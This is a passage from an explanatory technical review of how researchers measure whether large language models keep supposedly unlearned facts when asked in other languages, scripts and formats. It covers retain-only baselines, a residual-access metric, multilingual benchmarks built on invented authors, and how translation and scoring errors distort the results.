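# Measuring residual factual knowledge across languages and formats after unlearning

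## What a test of unlearning outside English measures

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen some part of its training data. For large language models, that part is usually a body of text or a set of facts about someone. One motive is privacy law, since the European Union's data-protection regulation and California's consumer privacy act both let people demand the deletion of their data. Another is copyright disputes. The most reliable method would be to retrain the model from scratch without that data, but for models with billions of parameters this is too expensive to repeat for every request. Engineers therefore train the finished model a little further, in a way meant to remove the unwanted facts.

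Researchers usually check whether unlearning has removed facts by asking the model questions in English. A model can pass this check and still answer the same questions in Russian, or in Hindi written with Latin letters. Tests in other languages are meant to detect this remaining knowledge. The first papers on such tests appeared in 2024 and the larger test sets in 2026. Most of the evidence comes from small models, of roughly 3 to 12 billion parameters, that the researchers had first taught the facts.

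### The models that a test compares

Every test starts from a *forget set* of facts that the model should lose and a *retain set* of facts that it should keep. The *original model* has learned both sets. Applying an unlearning method to it produces the *unlearned model*.

A third model, the *retain-only model*, is the standard of comparison. It goes through the same training as the original, except that it never sees the forget set. It shows what unlearning tries to produce, which is a model without the facts. Researchers also call it the oracle, the Retrain model or the gold standard, but in one early paper "Oracle" means a model that was unlearned one language at a time.

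Five unlearning methods recur in the tests. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, making the forget-set text less probable with each step. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes it as unstable in large models and likely to damage unrelated abilities. Gradient difference (GradDiff) adds ordinary training on the retain set to preserve other facts. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the correct answers in the forget set as responses to avoid, and its updates weaken as those answers become less likely than they were at the start. SimNPO drops NPO's comparison with the starting model. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) disturbs the internal activations of selected layers while the model processes forget-set text.

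Bronec and Helcl (2026) observe in *Thesis Proposal* that every available unlearning method that removes a measurable share of the unwanted facts also makes the model significantly less useful. A damaged model gives fewer correct answers about everything, which a careless tester can mistake for forgetting.

### Why the facts are invented

Most multilingual tests rest on one English dataset, *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 wrote its 4,000 question-answer pairs, 20 about each of 200 fictitious authors. The dataset comes with three ready-made divisions, in which the forget set covers 1, 5 or 10 percent of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people) and the retain set covers the rest.

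Researchers know where a model learned each fact about TOFU's invented authors, because the only source is fine-tuning, the short extra training on the dataset itself. They can't trace the source of a fact about a real novelist, or how often it appeared in training, because nobody knows exactly what is in the trillions of words from the web used for a large model's first training. They can also train a retain-only model without repeating that first training, since they need only redo the fine-tuning with some authors left out. Maini and colleagues also argue that invented authors make the test more realistic. It is hard to say what forgetting a former president would even mean, and the people who ask for erasure are more likely to be private individuals who, like the invented authors, are barely mentioned elsewhere.

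In a first draft of 50 invented authors, produced with a generic instruction, GPT-4 placed most births between 1970 and 1980, especially in 1975, and filled the book titles with words like "tides" and "shadows". A model that had never been trained on these authors could have guessed a fair number of the answers. The researchers therefore fixed each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance, and drew words for the titles from a catalogue of real books. This left fewer answers open to guessing, but some remained. For example, a model needs no fine-tuning to infer that an author with an Azerbaijani name was probably born in Azerbaijan.

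A model may store a fact it recently learned from a single question-answer pair differently from one it learned from thousands of documents in a dozen languages. Successful unlearning of the first kind of fact does not necessarily mean the same method will work on the second.

### Forgetting that stays in one language

Choi, Min and Choo (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, used only English data to make BLOOM, an openly available multilingual model, unlearn a set of sentences. They then measured memorization accuracy, the share of positions in a text where the model's top guess for the next token (a word or piece of a word) is correct. This accuracy barely fell in the other languages. They also tested a second multilingual family, XGLM. The models had about 0.56 to 3 billion parameters, and the data were parallel translations of web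 text and simple facts.

The direction of Choi and colleagues' findings has held up, but their measure helps explain why later tests look different. Before any unlearning, the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM predicted 35.8 percent of the tokens in the English forget set and 36.6 percent in a separate set of English sentences that nobody tried to remove. By this measure, the model had memorized the forget sentences no better than the others, and most of its correct predictions presumably came from the ordinary predictability of English prose. Choi and colleagues used existing models without first teaching them anything new, so they had no retain-only model to show how low the score would be for a model that had never seen the forget sentences. When accuracy in French stays at 35 percent, the figure alone cannot show how much of it came from having seen the sentences.

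In *Learn and Unlearn*, Lu and Koehn (2024) trained a multilingual model on fake news in one language, found that it spread to others, and found that standard unlearning did not remove it. Each training run introduced the false story in only one language, so whatever remained in the others had got there by transfer inside the model. Without that control, a model that retains a fact in Spanish after English unlearning may have been trained on it in Spanish too. Lu and Koehn note that real misinformation tends to circulate in several languages at once, which their design leaves out.

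### Routes, and a running example

A *probe* is one question, in one language, script and format, that tests one fact. The *source language* is the language used for unlearning, and the *evaluation language* is the language of the question. A question in one language can require an answer in another, so *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *route* for a pair of a question language and an answer language. On a *native route*, the two languages are the same.

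Suppose a question asks for the full name of an author born in Baku, and the correct answer is "Elvin Mammadov". (TOFU has an invented author of that name, but the pairing with this question and all the numbers given for it below are made up.) An engineer makes a model unlearn the fact in English. A tester then asks the question in Russian and gets an answer in Cyrillic, which is the native Russian route, or asks in Russian for an answer in English. Either method can recover the name even when the English question does not.

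The researcher fine-tunes a base model on the forget and retain sets together to produce the original model, and fine-tunes the same base model on the retain set alone to produce the retain-only model. The researcher then applies the unlearning method to the original model in the source language, which produces the unlearned model. All three models receive the same probes in every evaluation language, and the researcher compares their scores.

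### Residual access

Skow and colleagues turn that comparison into one number per route, the *residual access*:

R = (p_U − p_O) / (p_FT − p_O)

Here p_FT is the score of the original, fine-tuned model, p_O is the score of the retain-only model (O for oracle), and p_U is the score of the unlearned model. The score is the answer likelihood. To compute it, the researcher feeds the correct answer to the model token by token, records the probability the model gives each token, and corrects for answer length so that long names do not score lower just because they have more tokens. Each model's score on a route is the average over that route's probes.

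Suppose that on the native Russian route, the model gives the answers about Baku authors an average likelihood of 0.40 before unlearning and 0.12 after, while the retain-only model gives them 0.05. Then R = (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.35 = 0.20, so one fifth of the original gap between the model and the retain-only model remains. At R = 0 the unlearned model gives the answers the same average likelihood as the retain-only model, and at R = 1 unlearning has not changed that likelihood.

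Subtracting p_O sets the score for perfect unlearning at zero in every language. *Multilingual Amnesia* (Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the plain ratio of the likelihood after unlearning to the likelihood before, which with the same numbers is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.30. Perfect unlearning would score 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 on this scale, and that figure would vary by language because some answers are easier to guess in some languages. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of points by which a correctness score falls. A ten-point drop is nearly all of an original score of 11 but very little of a score of 93. Figures from different papers must therefore be converted before they are compared, which is impossible without the retain-only model's scores.

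R can be negative. If the unlearned model had given the answers a probability of 0.01, R would be −0.04 / 0.35, or about −0.11. Such a model gives the true answer a lower probability than a model that never saw the fact, which is a sign of the deletion and shouldn't be counted as extra success. R is also unstable when the original model barely knew the fact. If the original gives the answer 0.06 and the retain-only model gives it 0.05, a change of 0.005 in the unlearned model's probability moves R by 0.5. In parts of their analysis, Skow and colleagues therefore count a route only if the original model's probability is at least 0.10 and at least 0.05 above the retain-only model's.

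R is an average, so it doesn't show how the remaining knowledge is spread across facts. An R of 0.20 could mean that every fact has faded to a fifth of its former strength, or that four facts in five are gone and the fifth is untouched. If 20 percent of the answers keep their likelihood of 0.40 and 80 percent fall to 0.05, the mean is 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.12, the same as if every answer had fallen to 0.12. The difference matters to a person whose name is among the untouched 20 percent. R also doesn't measure the share of questions that the model would answer correctly in generated text. A likelihood of 0.12 per token may or may not be enough for the model to produce the name when it writes freely, so Skow and colleagues also check generated answers.

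### The main test sets

Most of the evidence comes from six test sets from 2026. The Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor, by Skow and colleagues, covers by far the most languages. It stores each fact's score by the language in which the model learned the fact, the language of unlearning, and the languages of the question and answer. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) translates TOFU into a handful of languages and adds Hindi and Chinese written in Latin letters. *Multilingual Amnesia* and the study by Xiang and colleagues also use translations of TOFU. *μ²-Bench* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses newly invented people, and *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Shao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses real events in its CLLPU benchmark.

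| Test set | Languages | Facts | Models | Translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-lingual Unlearning Tensor (Skow and colleagues) | 174 language–script pairs in 18 scripts, 101 of them low-resource | TOFU authors (10% forget set); short novels and biographies from the LUME benchmark | Tiny Aya Global, Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5.2-chat |
| CLLPU (Shao and colleagues) | Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, French, German, Japanese, Spanish, Swahili, Thai | 800 matched pairs of real facts from Wikipedia topics later than the model's release | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
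| μ²-Bench (Hwang and colleagues) | Afrikaans, Chinese, English, German, Greek, Indonesian, Korean, Latvian, Macedonian, Spanish, Thai, Urdu | 250 invented people with 20 attributes each | Gemma3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5.4-mini |
| Seven-variant TOFU (Lizzo and Heck) | Chinese, English, Hindi, Italian, Spanish; romanized Chinese and Hindi | TOFU authors (10% forget set) | Mistral, Llama and Aya-23 families | Standard romanization schemes for the two Latin-letter variants |
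| Multilingual Amnesia (Farashah and colleagues) | Arabic, English, Farsi, French, Hebrew, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Russian | TOFU authors (1% forget set); national stereotypes | Aya-Expanse-8B | Google's translation service |
| Five-language TOFU (Xiang and colleagues) | Chinese, English, German, Russian, Turkish | TOFU authors (1% forget set) | Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma2-9B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

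Bronec and Helcl say that results in this area are hard to compare because studies use different data and different measures. The studies' designs support this, and a table would not show all of the differences.

One of them is the language in which the model learned the facts. Farashah and colleagues and Shao and colleagues taught the facts in all ten of their languages before unlearning in one, so it is unsurprising if a fact remains in Japanese, where it was also taught. Xiang and colleagues mostly taught the facts in a single language. Their Qwen2.5-7B that learned about the authors in English scored 93 on English questions and only 10 on Turkish ones before unlearning, so there was little knowledge in Turkish that could remain afterward. Hwang and colleagues deliberately divide their languages, using four for teaching and unlearning and four only for testing. In one arrangement the four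 teaching languages all use the Latin alphabet, and in the other none does.

The retain-only model also differs between studies. In the Tensor, each of the 103 fine-tuned originals has its own, trained the same way but without the forget set. CLLPU has one, which went through the same full fine-tuning on the retain set. In μ²-Bench, the retain-only model was also trained on the retained people in the held-out languages, unlike the original. A gap between the two models in Urdu, for example, may therefore come partly from the extra training in that language. Since the invented people's attributes come from fixed lists, this training could also make the retain-only model better at plausible guesses, which would make the leftover knowledge look smaller. Lizzo and Heck describe their statistical test as comparing the unlearned model with the original, with a high p-value meaning success. This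 must be a slip of wording, because a model indistinguishable from the original has forgotten nothing. The test that Maini and colleagues devised compares the unlearned model with the retain-only model.

Researchers also choose when to stop unlearning, and that choice changes what the scores in other languages mean. Skow and colleagues stop at the first checkpoint where the source languages have closed on average 95 percent of their gap to the retain-only model, and none less than 90 percent. They then measure how much knowledge remains in the other languages. Hwang and colleagues fix retention instead. They tune each method so that the retain-set answers keep 90 percent of their former likelihood in the teaching languages, then measure how much the model forgets. A method can do well under one rule and poorly under the other without the results conflicting.

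TOFU's 1 percent forget set is small, with 40 questions about two authors, while its 10 percent set has 400 questions about 20 authors. Answers about the same author tend to be right or wrong together, so 40 questions about two people give less information than 40 questions about 40 people. Xiang and colleagues repeat their runs with five different forget sets and report the spread, which helps a lot.

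CLLPU is the only set that uses no invented people. Each fact comes from a Wikipedia article about an event that happened after the release of Llama 3.1. Each fact to be forgotten is paired with a similar fact that the model should retain, so a question about Hurricane Helene is paired with one about Hurricane Milton. The facts are real, but the model still learned them by fine-tuning. The Tensor has a side test on 100 news documents with human translations in eight languages, so that test at least doesn't depend on machine translation.

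Shao and colleagues also ask whether forgetting should spread across languages at all, which the other designs do not address. In common-goal forgetting, the fact should vanish in every language. In language-conditioned forgetting, it should vanish in one language and stay available in the others, so a correct answer in Russian is a success if Russian is one of those others. They built no retain-only model for language-conditioned forgetting because no training set obviously corresponds to that goal, and R is undefined without such a model. A request to delete someone's data calls for common-goal forgetting, so every answer that names Elvin Mammadov counts against the model.

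### Four ways to misread the result

The measured result depends on the translation, the question format and the scorer as well as on what the model knows, and each of these can introduce errors. Translation errors mostly make the test underestimate residual knowledge. Shao and colleagues give the example of "which city" being translated as a general "where". A model that replies "Azerbaijan" has answered the translated question correctly, but the fact is scored as forgotten because the reference answer is "Baku". A translation can also make the test overestimate residual knowledge by giving away the answer. The Russian past-tense verb for "was born" marks the author's gender, so a question that uses this verb and asks for the author's gender contains its own answer.

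A badly chosen format can make a test overestimate or underestimate what the model still knows. A multiple-choice question with four options shows the model the name "Elvin Mammadov", and random guessing gets a quarter of the answers right, so the raw score is inflated. Free-answer questions can underestimate knowledge, because a model that writes poor Swahili may fail to produce a name that it would have picked from a list. The choice of script and wording can also hide knowledge. If the engineer unlearned with questions in romanized Hindi and the tester uses romanized Hindi again, the test will miss whatever the model still knows in the native script.

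When scoring misses correct answers, it always makes the residual knowledge look smaller than it is. Asked in Russian, the model may write "Эльвин Мамедов", which is normally transliterated as "Elvin Mamedov". A program that compares this letter by letter with "Elvin Mammadov" finds no match and gives a correct answer a score of zero. Russian names also change their endings according to their grammatical role, so even a Cyrillic answer key will miss some correct answers. Farashah and colleagues left out ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap, because it works poorly for languages whose words take many forms, such as Arabic and Farsi.

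Lucky guesses also make residual knowledge look larger than it is. Mammadov is one of the most common surnames in Azerbaijan, so a model that was never trained on the author may well produce it when the prompt mentions a writer from Baku. A lenient scorer will give half a mark for the surname.

Comparison with the two reference models exposes much of this. If the original model also fails a probe, the fault probably lies with the translation, the format or the scorer, and the unlearned model's failure on that probe isn't evidence of forgetting. If the retain-only model passes, the answer could be guessed. R also stays the same when a test multiplies all three scores by the same factor or adds the same amount to each. Suppose that out of 100 Russian probes, the original model answers 80 correctly, the retain-only model 4 and the unlearned model 42, so R = 38/76 = 0.50. A scorer that misses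 half the correct answers from each model reports 40, 2 and 21, and R is 19/38, still 0.50. Blind guessing among four options raises the lowest scores most, but it also leaves R unchanged on average.

This repair works only if the error affects all three models in the same way, which it may not do after unlearning. Hwang and colleagues found that unlearning can cause models to mix languages in their answers. An unlearned model might then write half of the name in Cyrillic and half in Latin letters where the original used one script. If the scorer in the example recognizes only 10 of the unlearned model's 42 correct answers, but still counts 40 and 2 correct answers for the other two models, R is 8/38, or 0.21, although the true value is 0.50. A scorer that worked well on the original model's answers can therefore fail on the unlearned model's, so a tester has to check it on those answers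 before trusting the result.

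## Translating the probe questions

Probe questions in languages other than English are usually machine translations. Four of the six main test sets are translations of TOFU, made separately by Lizzo and Heck, Farashah and colleagues, Xiang and colleagues, and Skow and colleagues. The last three all include Russian questions about the same authors but word them differently, so their Russian results may differ partly for that reason.

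To prepare a set of translated probe questions, researchers have to specify each fact and its type of answer, translate the question, check the translation, repair or discard faulty translations, and have people audit the rest. Specifying the fact comes first because nobody can check a translation without a statement of the question's intended meaning.

### Fixing the fact and the type of answer

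For CLLPU, Shao and colleagues made a structured record of each fact before writing a question about it. The record holds the relation (place of birth, for example), the exact information wanted, the answer, the type of answer, a plain statement of the fact, and the Wikipedia passage that supports it. A record about Elvin Mammadov's birthplace would give the answer as "Baku" and its type as "city". The researchers excluded facts that combine several claims, need evidence from more than one passage, or have no short answer.

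Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview then received the record, but not the article, and wrote a core question to fit the answer, along with three rewordings. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviewed the English questions, and a human reader went through all 1,600 groups of four.

TOFU has no such records. One of its questions is about the city and country where the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the reference answer is a full sentence naming Kuwait City and Kuwait. A model that retains only the country has half of the answer, and a translation that drops either place changes how much a correct reply must contain. Anyone translating TOFU should therefore write the records first, even if each is only a line in a spreadsheet. Each line should include the person's gender, because many other languages require it in questions where English rarely does.

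### How a translation changes the question

A bilingual reader in a hurry can easily miss the change from "which city" to "where", because the translation still reads well. The French TOFU of Farashah and colleagues contains a similar slip. The English question is about the recognition Al-Kuwaiti has received for his writing, but the French version leaves out "for his writing". This omission probably does little damage, because the fine-tuning data is unlikely to mention honours for anything else.

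Grammatical errors are most likely when a program inserts a name into a ready-made sentence. Earlier fill-in-the-blank tests of factual knowledge had this problem. *Multilingual LAMA* (mLAMA; Kassner, Dufter and Schütze, 2021) covered 53 languages by machine-translating English templates such as "X was born in Y" and putting names in the blanks. A Russian template with the masculine verb *rodilsya* is wrong for every woman. The place name also needs a case ending, so "in Moscow" is *v Moskve*, not *v Moskva*. In Turkish the ending depends on the vowels of the name, so Baku takes *-de* and London takes *-da*.

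Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) had already dealt with this in *X-FACTR*, a similar test in 23 languages. They marked the grammatical form that each blank needed and inflected the inserted words to match. Without such corrections, a model that knows a fact may still fail because the sentence is unnatural. In unlearning research, Bronec and Helcl mention that Choi and colleagues used BMLAMA53, a later set of translated facts with single-word answers.

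Translating each question whole, with the name in place, avoids most of this, because the translator can make the sentence agree with the name. But agreement can also reveal information that the English question doesn't. Skow and colleagues print a Hindi translation of a prompt asking which genre the author Kalkidan Abera mainly writes in. The Hindi verb is feminine (*likhtī hain*, "writes"), although the English doesn't indicate gender. This does no harm in a question about genre, but if the question asked for the author's name, a model that didn't know it could rule out men's names.

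Names can also give away the answer. "Al-Kuwaiti" already points to the birthplace in English. The Indonesian version of the birthplace question changes it to "al-Kuwait", so the question contains the name of the country, and the answer is Kuwait City. The model replied in Indonesian that the man, whom it called "al-Kate", grew up in Kuwait City. Farashah and colleagues print this reply as an example of knowledge that survived unlearning in English, but the model could have taken the answer from the question.

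Their averages are better evidence for the same claim. After unlearning in English with gradient difference, the model gave the Indonesian answers a likelihood of 0.28. The likelihood was 0.95 before unlearning and 0.08 for the retain-only model, so R is 0.23.

An unusually high score from the retain-only model can point to a leak. In the same study, that model gave the Hindi answers a likelihood of 0.31, compared with 0.08 to 0.13 in the other nine languages. This is a good reason to reread the Hindi questions, but it doesn't prove a leak, because the way the model splits Hindi words into tokens can also raise the average.

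### Giving the translator enough to work with

For each translation, Shao and colleagues give Gemini the record, which fixes the fact and the type of answer, and the English question, which fixes the intent and shows whether this is the core question or a rewording. Gemini may change word order, grammar and the form of names and dates, but it may not widen or narrow the question. The record for the birthplace question gives the type as "city", so a Russian translation may ask *v kakom gorode* ("in which city") but not *gde* ("where").

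Skow and colleagues gave their translator, GPT-5.2-chat, the question and answer together but no separate record. They instructed it to leave no clauses in English, to preserve how the answer relates to the fact, and to copy certain placeholders (coded strings with a serial number) exactly.

Skow and colleagues don't explain what these placeholders protect. Names, dates and numbers are likely candidates, since translators often damage them. But the author's name appears in Devanagari script in the printed Hindi example, so either no placeholder covered it or a later step converted it.

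If a placeholder replaces a name, the translator can't tell whether the verb should be masculine or feminine and can't add a case ending to the name. Templates cause the same problem. Placeholders are safer for dates and identification numbers. If they must cover names, the translator needs to know the person's gender, and someone has to reread the sentence after the name goes back in.

### Checking and repairing single questions

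Blind back-translation is the easiest way to check a single translated question. In CLLPU, Gemini translates each question and answer back into English without seeing the original, then compares the two English versions in a separate step. If "In which city was Elvin Mammadov born?" comes back as "Where was Elvin Mammadov born?", the pair fails, and Gemini translates it again and repeats the check.

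Back-translation into English cannot reveal grammatical features that English doesn't mark, such as the gender of a verb. The feminine Hindi verb comes back as "writes", and a Russian sentence that uses a masculine verb for a woman comes back as a correct "was born". This check therefore tends to miss broken agreement and leaked gender. When one model translates in both directions, it can also make a mistake in the first translation and undo it in the back-translation.

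Shao and colleagues recognized that Gemini's translations and its checks could share errors, so they had GPT-5.5 compare every translated pair with the record and the English question, without access to Gemini's verdict. A reviewer that reads the target language directly can catch faults that back-translation hides, but only if its instructions mention them. CLLPU searched the English questions for leaked answers. Its criteria for the translations cover the fact, intent, answer type, role of the wording and fluency, but do not mention answers that the translation itself gives away.

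A few rules keep repairs from distorting the result:

- Whoever repairs a question should not see the unlearned model's answers. Otherwise, repairs will gather on the questions that this model failed and push its score up.
- A discarded question has to go from all three models' scores. If the test compares languages, it has to go from every language in the comparison, so that Swahili and Russian cover the same facts.
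- A failure by the original model is a reason to reread a question, not to delete it automatically. If the tester keeps only the questions that the original answered, its score becomes 100 percent by construction, which makes R too small.

### Screening whole languages

With 174 language–script pairs to cover, Skow and colleagues checked translations mainly at the level of whole languages. They first chose a translator from nine candidate models. For each TOFU question–answer pair, GPT-5.4 picked the better of two unlabelled translations, one from the candidate and one from NLLB-200, Meta's open translation system for about 200 languages.

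GPT-5.2-chat won 94.8 percent of its comparisons on average across 40 languages. GPT-5 won nearly the same share, 94.4 percent across 30 languages, so the choice between them depended partly on language coverage. Even the weakest candidate, GPT-5-chat, beat NLLB 82.4 percent of the time. The judge and eight of the nine candidates came from OpenAI, and a language model may score translations from related models higher because of their style.

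GPT-5.4 also graded each translation from 1 to 5 on four criteria. On average, GPT-5.2-chat outscored NLLB by 1.99 points for meaning, 1.59 for consistency of the answer, 2.47 for fluency, and 1.04 for names and numbers. Fluency, which had the largest gap, matters less to a probe than the meaning and the answer.

Skow and colleagues acknowledge that beating NLLB does not establish absolute quality. However, because no grade can be lower than 1, the size of the lead sets a minimum for the new translations' average grade. In Traditional Chinese the lead for meaning was 3.44 points, so the new translations averaged at least 4.44. The leads in Igbo (1.20) and Indonesian (1.24) guarantee averages of only 2.20 and 2.24. A small lead can mean that both translations are good or that both are poor. The comparison also covers only a small part of the test set. At least eight of the 40 languages, including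 Greek, Amharic and Yoruba, aren't among the final 174.

To judge absolute quality, Skow and colleagues combined four kinds of evidence:

- COMETKiwi is a neural model that estimates the quality of a translation from the source text and the translation alone, with no human reference translation. The median score across languages was 0.768.
- They subtracted the COMETKiwi score of the NLLB translation from that of their own, using 200 text segments per language.
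- NLLB translated the new versions back into English. In 54 languages, they compared the result with the original by chrF++, which counts shared character sequences and words (median 69.5 out of 100), and by closeness of meaning (median 0.955 out of 1).
- They counted the question-answer pairs for which translation failed or produced a malformed record.

Back-translating with a different system keeps a model from hiding its own mistakes by reversing them. But NLLB, the system used for back-translation, had just done worse in most of the comparisons. A poor back-translation can result from NLLB's errors in translating into English as easily as from a faulty question, particularly in languages where NLLB is weak.

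The screening rule flags any language that scores far below the others. The cut-off is the median minus 3 × 1.4826 × MAD, where MAD (median absolute deviation) is the typical distance of a language's score from the median. For COMETKiwi, the cut-off was 0.301, and no language fell below it.

That result is weak evidence of quality, because the cut-off depends on the scores of the languages being tested. Working backward from the median, the MAD must have been about 0.105. If the scores had been closer together, with a MAD of 0.02, the cut-off would have been about 0.68, and a language at 0.50 would have failed instead of passing easily. Adding more badly translated languages widens the spread and lowers the cut-off further. An absolute threshold, set by having bilingual readers grade a few languages, would avoid this problem.

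The other cut-offs flagged one language for falling too far below NLLB on COMETKiwi, four for poor chrF++ scores and seven for poor scores on closeness of meaning. In 19 languages, more than half of the pairs failed outright. The published summary of problem languages leaves out this last measure. It lists seven languages with at least one outlying score and two without NLLB diagnostics. At least ten of the 19 must therefore be counted as having no issues or be missing from the summary, since its categories add up to 161 languages.

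Skow and colleagues excluded four languages, Chokwe, Dyula, Fon and Tosk Albanian, from fine-tuning because they had outlying scores on two or more measures. All four stayed in the test set, so questions too unreliable for fine-tuning could still be used as probes.

A later filter provides a partial check on the translations. Skow and colleagues test whether a model that learned the facts in one language can give the answers in another, using the same minimums as for R but measuring the gain over the base model. A language with mostly broken questions would usually fail this test, but so would a language that the model barely reads. On native routes, 65.5 percent of languages passed for Qwen3-4B but only 29.6 percent for Llama-3.2-3B. Both models received the same translations, so the weakness of the model must explain much of the failure.

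All of these measures describe a language as a whole, so a language with a good average can still have many questions that ask for the wrong thing.

### What a human audit can show

After the automatic checks, Shao and colleagues had people read 2,000 translated items in 20 rounds of 100. Each item went to an annotator who knew English and the target language, and all 2,000 passed.

If a share q of the items is faulty and a reader recognizes every fault, the probability of finding no faults in a random sample of n items is (1 − q)^n. This probability is 5 percent when q is about 3/n, which can be taken as the highest plausible fault rate if the reader finds no faults. For n = 2,000, that rate is 0.15 percent, or about 97 of CLLPU's 64,800 translated items.

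The sample gives weaker assurance about any single language, since all 97 faulty items could be in Swahili, for example. If the sample was spread evenly over the nine languages, each had about 222 items, too few to rule out a fault rate of 1.3 percent.

| Audit | Items read | Highest plausible fault rate after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Farashah and colleagues, per language | 100 | 3% |
| Shao and colleagues, per language if evenly spread | about 222 | 1.3% |
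| Bronec and Helcl, planned, per language | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Shao and colleagues, all languages together | 2,000 | 0.15% |

These figures are based on the assumption that annotators miss no errors. Shao and colleagues asked annotators to judge fluency and naturalness as well as meaning, so it is surprising that all 2,000 items passed. The translations may be excellent, or the annotators may have been lenient. Only one annotator checked each item, so disagreement can't be measured, and Shao and colleagues don't mention including deliberately flawed items to test the annotators.

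They also sampled only translations that GPT-5.5 had accepted. That works for checking the finished set, but it can't show how many faults the earlier stages caught or whether the two anchors worked better than an ordinary translation prompt would have.

Farashah and colleagues had native speakers check 100 Google-translated items per language from TOFU and their stereotype data. The speakers found the meaning accurate and suggested only minor stylistic changes. The researchers note that the sentences are short, which makes serious errors less likely.

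A random sample of this kind contains few of the questions that matter, though, because their forget set has only 40 of TOFU's 4,000 questions. Even if all 100 items had come from TOFU, only one on average would have belonged to the forget set, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. The missing "for his writing" and the "al-Kuwait" question both concern an author in the forget set. Auditors should therefore sample from the forget set or, when it is this small, read all of it.

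Farashah and colleagues list translation among their limitations. Their model was most useful in English, and they could not tell how much of this gap came from losses in translation and how much from the model's weaker ability in other languages.

A test can avoid machine translation by using text that people have translated. The news documents in the Tensor's side test come from LORELEI (Low Resource Languages for Emergent Incidents), a collection made for language technology in such languages. The eight languages are English, Hindi, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Swahili, Bengali and Vietnamese. The prompt is the beginning or a middle part of a document, so there is no question whose scope a translator could change.

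Skow and colleagues used these documents to test COVER, their method for choosing the languages in which to unlearn. Compared with an average choice of languages, COVER lowered residual access in the remaining languages by 6.1 percent for Tiny Aya and 2.6 percent for Qwen when the prompt started at the beginning of a document. The reductions were 2.0 and 0.9 percent when the prompt started in the middle. On machine-translated TOFU, they ranged from 7.8 to 27.3 percent.

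The benefit also appears with human translations, so machine translation alone probably did not create it. The benefit is smaller there, but the reason is harder to determine because the LORELEI test also replaces short questions about invented authors with passages of real news. Isolating the effect of translation would require testing the same model on the same facts in both human and machine translations.

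### What broken probes do to the result

Suppose that 30 of 100 Russian probes are broken, so that no model can give the expected answer, and that the unlearned model would answer 10 percent of sound probes correctly. It would then get 7 of the 70 sound probes right and none of the broken ones. Its measured accuracy would be 7 percent instead of 10 percent, making the unlearning look more effective than it was.

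This error can cancel out of R, as a scorer's misses do when they affect all three models alike. If every model has the same average score c on a share b of the probes, each model's overall average changes from p to (1 − b)p + bc, and R stays the same. The table uses an original model that answers 80 percent of sound probes and a retain-only model that answers 4 percent.

| 100 probes | Original | Retain-only | Unlearned | R |
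|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sound | 80 | 4 | 10 | 6 / 76 = 0.079 |
| 30 broken for every model | 56 | 2.8 | 7 | 4.2 / 53.2 = 0.079 |
| 10 give the answer away to every model | 82 | 13.6 | 19 | 5.4 / 68.4 = 0.079 |
| 30 broken, but the original learned their answers | 80 | 2.8 | 7 | 4.2 / 77.2 = 0.054 |

The result in the last row can occur when the original model learned the facts from the same translations that later serve as probes, as in the studies by Farashah et al. and Shao et al. During fine-tuning, the original model learns to reply "Baku" to a question that literally asks "where". The retain-only model gives the natural reply, "Azerbaijan". After unlearning, the model may give that reply too, even if it could still name the city when asked for one. R then falls by nearly a third, although the model's knowledge of the birthplace has not changed.

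For the same reason, a high score from such an original model doesn't show that the translations are correct. In the study by Farashah and colleagues, the original model gave the correct answers a likelihood of 0.90 to 0.98 in every language, which shows that it had learned the pairs, including any faulty ones. CLLPU partly guards against this because its model trained only on the core questions. If the model answers a core question but fails its rewordings, someone should reread the translations.

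Consistent translation errors do less harm here than occasional ones. If every "which city" in the Russian data were translated as "where", the retain-only model would learn from the retained authors to answer such questions with a city.

In the Tensor's single-language runs, the original model was trained on the facts in one language and was not trained on the translated probes in the others. A broken probe in these runs is therefore more likely to make all three models fail alike, and R corrects for this.

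Even then, the correction reduces precision. The standard error of a 10 percent access rate is 3.0 percentage points with 100 sound probes and 3.6 with 70. Counting only this source of error, the standard error of R grows from about 0.039 to 0.047, and restoring the original precision would take 143 probes with the same share of faults. R also doesn't cover the thirty facts that have no working Russian probe, and the model might still output any of them.

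### A minimum check for a small budget

A useful check of a 40-question forget set in a handful of languages takes two language models and one fluent reader per language for an hour or two.

1. Write one line per fact with the answer, its type, and the person's gender. Split questions that ask for two things.
2. Let one model translate with that line in view, and let the other translate the result back without seeing the original. Compare the two English versions for changes in the type of answer.
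3. Give the fluent reader all 40 questions without the answer key. For each one, the reader notes what kind of answer it calls for, whether anything in it hints at the answer, and whether a native speaker would write it that way. Mix in five deliberately spoiled questions to see whether the reader notices them.
4. Put the questions to the original and retain-only models. Reread those that the original fails and those that the retain-only model answers. Make all repairs before testing the unlearned model.
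5. Publish the number of repaired and discarded questions for each language, along with the translations.

With 400 questions, the reader can review every question the automatic checks flagged and a random sample of 60 others. If all 60 are sound, a fault rate above 5 percent among the unflagged questions is unlikely. If several are faulty, the reader should review the rest.

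## Choosing the scripts, wordings and answer languages to test

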